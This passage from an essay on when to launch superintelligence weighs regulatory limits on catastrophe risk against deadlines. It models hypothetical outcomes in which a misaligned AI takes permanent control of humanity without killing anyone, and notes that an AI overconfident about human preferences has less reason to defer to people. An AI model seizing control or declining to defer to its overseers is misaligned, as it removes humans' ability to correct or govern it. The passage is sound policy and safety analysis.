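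### Separate limits on risk and delay

A regulator might require that a launch have at most a 10% risk of catastrophe and come within five years. In the fast case, waiting two years meets both limits. In the slow case, launching now is too risky and waiting ten years is too long, so neither is allowed.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies when a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly chance that humans permanently lose control of AI and how late any level of capability may arrive. Without further safety research, the most capable system in the paper's main scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap on risk allows. Reducing the danger that much would take at least 17 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development may last at most 30 months, and building the system also takes computing power.

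If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive this research is, so a regulator who announces both limits may be promising something impossible.

Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss of AI services to customers separately, so readers who weigh the two differently can use the same results. But the deadline represents only the lead over a rival developer, so a regulator who also cares about the people who die while waiting would need a third limit. A monthly cap can also allow a large total risk, since a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 26% over 30 months.

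### A takeover that kills nobody

In Bostrom's model, an outcome is a catastrophe only if it kills people. He says the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If an AI took permanent control but let people live long and pleasant lives, there would be no loss in his model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some reason to take seriously the possibility of a takeover without deaths. It reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that researchers think a broader group of catastrophes, which includes permanent loss of human control, is significantly more likely. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. A median forecast and a share of respondents are different statistics, so we cannot use them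 to work out how likely a takeover without deaths is.

A launch might also make war less likely, for example by helping governments to verify treaties. Suppose it has these effects:

| Choice | Chance of the war outcome | Chance of a takeover without deaths | Expected war deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not launch | 5% | 1% | 200 million |
| Launch | 2% | 5% | 80 million |

Launching prevents 120 million deaths in expectation but raises the chance of losing humanity's potential by four percentage points. The two effects balance if that loss counts as three billion deaths. The earlier range was one to six billion. Launching is better by the equivalent of 80 million deaths at the low end of that range and worse by 120 million at the high end. The choices are therefore unranked, and maximality permits both.

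The two versions of bracketing give different answers if we use the earlier figures for a takeover, in which a trillion different people exist with welfare of 39 instead of 40. Under bottom-up bracketing, we ignore those people, and launching is better because it prevents war deaths. Under top-down bracketing, not launching is better, because the expected loss of 40 billion units from takeovers exceeds the gain of 4.8 billion from fewer wars.

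Setting a separate limit for each risk may again rule out every option. If the regulator allows a 3% chance of the war outcome and a 2% chance of a takeover, launching exceeds the takeover limit and not launching exceeds the war limit. She can raise one of the limits, which means deciding which risk matters less. Or she can look for another option, such as a weaker system that helps to prevent war but could not take control.

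### Whether people's choices could supply the exchange rate

A government could try to infer the exchange rate from people's choices instead of debating it. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about whether people's behaviour shows much concern for the far future. One cited falling birth rates and the continued use of cheap fossil fuels as evidence that it does not. Another replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. We can't infer a rate from either kind of evidence, because people can have fewer children for many reasons, and governments can regulate waste to reassure voters who live nearby.

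A survey could yield an exchange rate between deaths and the loss outcome that no respondent accepts. Suppose researchers ask thousands of people whether they would prevent a war that kills three billion people or the loss outcome, and half choose each. The researchers might conclude that the loss outcome counts as three billion deaths. But half the respondents might equate it with one billion deaths and the other half with six billion. Or everyone might think the two catastrophes can't be ranked and pick one at random.

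AI developers face the same problem when they train models on human preferences. They usually ask people which of two answers is better, then train a model to predict those choices. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this method does not let people say the answers are incomparable. Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. They prove that she will then seem less than fully rational to the AI, even though her values are not confused. This matters for safety because, in the kind of model they study, an AI that is too sure of what people want has less reason to defer to someone it regards as irrational. They propose allowing people's preferences to be incomplete.

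In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) doubts that adding an extra survey answer would be enough. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while thinking about it. The choice looks the same in each case. A survey could offer "incommensurable" (meaning unranked) as an answer, but respondents would have to distinguish it from being indifferent or unsure. Wang thinks few people could do so reliably, and that relying on a small group of experts would be undemocratic.

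Researchers could avoid the technical word by varying the war's death toll, as in the survey design suggested earlier. They would still have to find out whether a respondent thinks there is no correct rate or does not know what it is.

Wang suggests giving an AI many scoring systems with slightly different weights for its goals. The AI would treat a choice as settled if every system gave the same answer and as hard otherwise. If the weights put the value of humanity's future anywhere from one trillion to 100 trillion life-years, the AI would recommend waiting two years in the fast case and report that the slow case was a hard choice. Reporting that difficulty is more honest than using a single rate fitted to forced choices. But somebody still has to decide which weights to include. If they all put the future's value below 10 trillion life-years, the AI would recommend launching now in the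 slow case without reporting any difficulty.
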